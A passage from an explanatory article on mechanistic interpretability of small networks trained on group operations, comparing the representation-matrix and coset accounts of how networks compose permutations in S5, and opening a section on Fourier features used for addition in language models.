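The width condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Li and colleagues say it may not be the tightest possible. Marchetti and colleagues later reduced the sufficient width from order 4^k to order k·2^k. They consider the remaining factor of 2^k optimal in a certain sense, so the width of a single hidden layer of this kind must grow exponentially with k. A recurrent network can avoid this growth because it reuses the same units for each number.

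### Two accounts of permutations

For permutations, reverse engineering produced two conflicting descriptions of the same kind of network. A permutation rearranges a set of objects, and performing two in a row gives a third. Five objects have 120 permutations, which form the group S5. A network can learn the 120 × 120 table of their combinations in the same way as an addition table, except that the order of the inputs matters.

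For permutations, the counterpart of a wave is a representation, which assigns a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to carrying out the two permutations in succession. A representation is irreducible if it cannot be split into smaller ones. For modular addition, these matrices are rotations by the angle w_k a, and their entries are the familiar cosines and sines.

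*A Toy Model of Universality* proposes that networks compute with such matrices. The embeddings supply the matrices for a and b, the hidden layer multiplies them, and the output weights compare the product with the matrix for each candidate c. For modular addition, this is the clock algorithm. In a ReLU network for S5, two irreducible representations, the sign (which only separates even permutations from odd ones) and the four-dimensional "standard" representation, explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Keeping only these two in the logits lowered the loss by 70%.

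Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. They found units whose input weights take the same value for whole sets of permutations, but no evidence that the hidden layer multiplies matrices, except in the trivial case of the sign.

A unit can test whether the combined permutation (first b, then a) moves object 1 to position 5. This happens when b moves object 1 to some position m and a moves whatever is at m to position 5. The unit's weight for b depends only on where b puts object 1, with values such as −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. Its weight for a depends only on which position a sends to position 5, with the same values but opposite signs. The two weights add up to zero exactly when the two positions match.

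When they don't match, the unit or a partner with reversed signs becomes active and lowers the logits of the 24 permutations that move object 1 to position 5, relative to the others. These permutations form a coset. There are 25 such cosets, one for each pair of object and position, and together they identify every permutation.

Stander and colleagues examined 128 networks for S5. In 126 of them, removing every unit without this coset structure left accuracy unchanged. They also replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which kept accuracy at 100% and lowered the loss. They treat this as evidence against the matrix account, but the argument is weak because the same replacement works in networks that add with waves, so the effect is not specific to cosets.

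Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, showed that both groups had described the individual units correctly but had missed how the units work together. A unit's input list has the form x·ρ(g)y, where ρ(g) is the matrix for permutation g, and x and y are fixed vectors. The vector y belongs to a small set of vectors that the matrices only rearrange. For the standard representation, this set is five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions.

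*A Toy Model of Universality* reports that such a list is built from the entries of one representation. The list is also constant on cosets, because many permutations leave y in the same place. Wu and colleagues prove that any list with both properties must have this form.

Their account also explains why networks learn the standard representation much more often than another one of the same dimension, which had been puzzling. A complete circuit needs one unit for each pair of vectors. The smallest set for the standard representation has five vectors, so its circuit needs 5² = 25 units. The smallest set for the other has ten, so its circuit needs 100.

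Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by using each to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy from its weights, in less time than it takes to try every input. For 100 networks trained on S5, the coset account always gave a bound of 0%. The new account gave at least 95% for 45 of them and averaged 50.4%. A failed bound does not refute an explanation, because the proof may be too loose. But in many of the failures, Wu and colleagues found that the network did deviate from their description, for example because some pairs of vectors had no unit.

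Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, and Marchetti and colleagues both treat this work as resolving the dispute. But Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of their S5 networks. The two descriptions of single units are compatible, but nobody has fully explained how all these networks combine their units.

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* has since proved that, for any finite group, early training almost surely leads each unit with a squared activation to a single irreducible representation. Within that representation, the unit's lists take the form x·ρ(g)y. The theorem does not require y to come from a small set, so it does not predict cosets. The cosets may depend on ReLU, which the proof does not cover.

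Jeong and colleagues tested whether representations also matter for learning. They used only the S5 table to calculate which 16 of the embedding's 120 dimensions belong to a four-dimensional representation that can tell all permutations apart. Confining the embeddings to those dimensions cut the median time to generalise from 64,050 steps to 150. Networks without this restriction ended with a median of 90.5% of the embedding's squared size in those dimensions, compared with 13.3% at random. However, eight of 20 runs ended with only 33% to 58% and still generalised fully. The result supports representations as the right coordinates for the embedding, but it does not distinguish between the two accounts of the hidden layer, because the coset units use the same dimensions.

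### Ordinary addition in language models

Ordinary addition does not wrap around, but the last digit of the sum does, so waves can help compute it too. A wave that repeats every ten numbers, for example, has the same value for all numbers with the same last digit. Zhou, Fu and colleagues reported such features in language models in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024).
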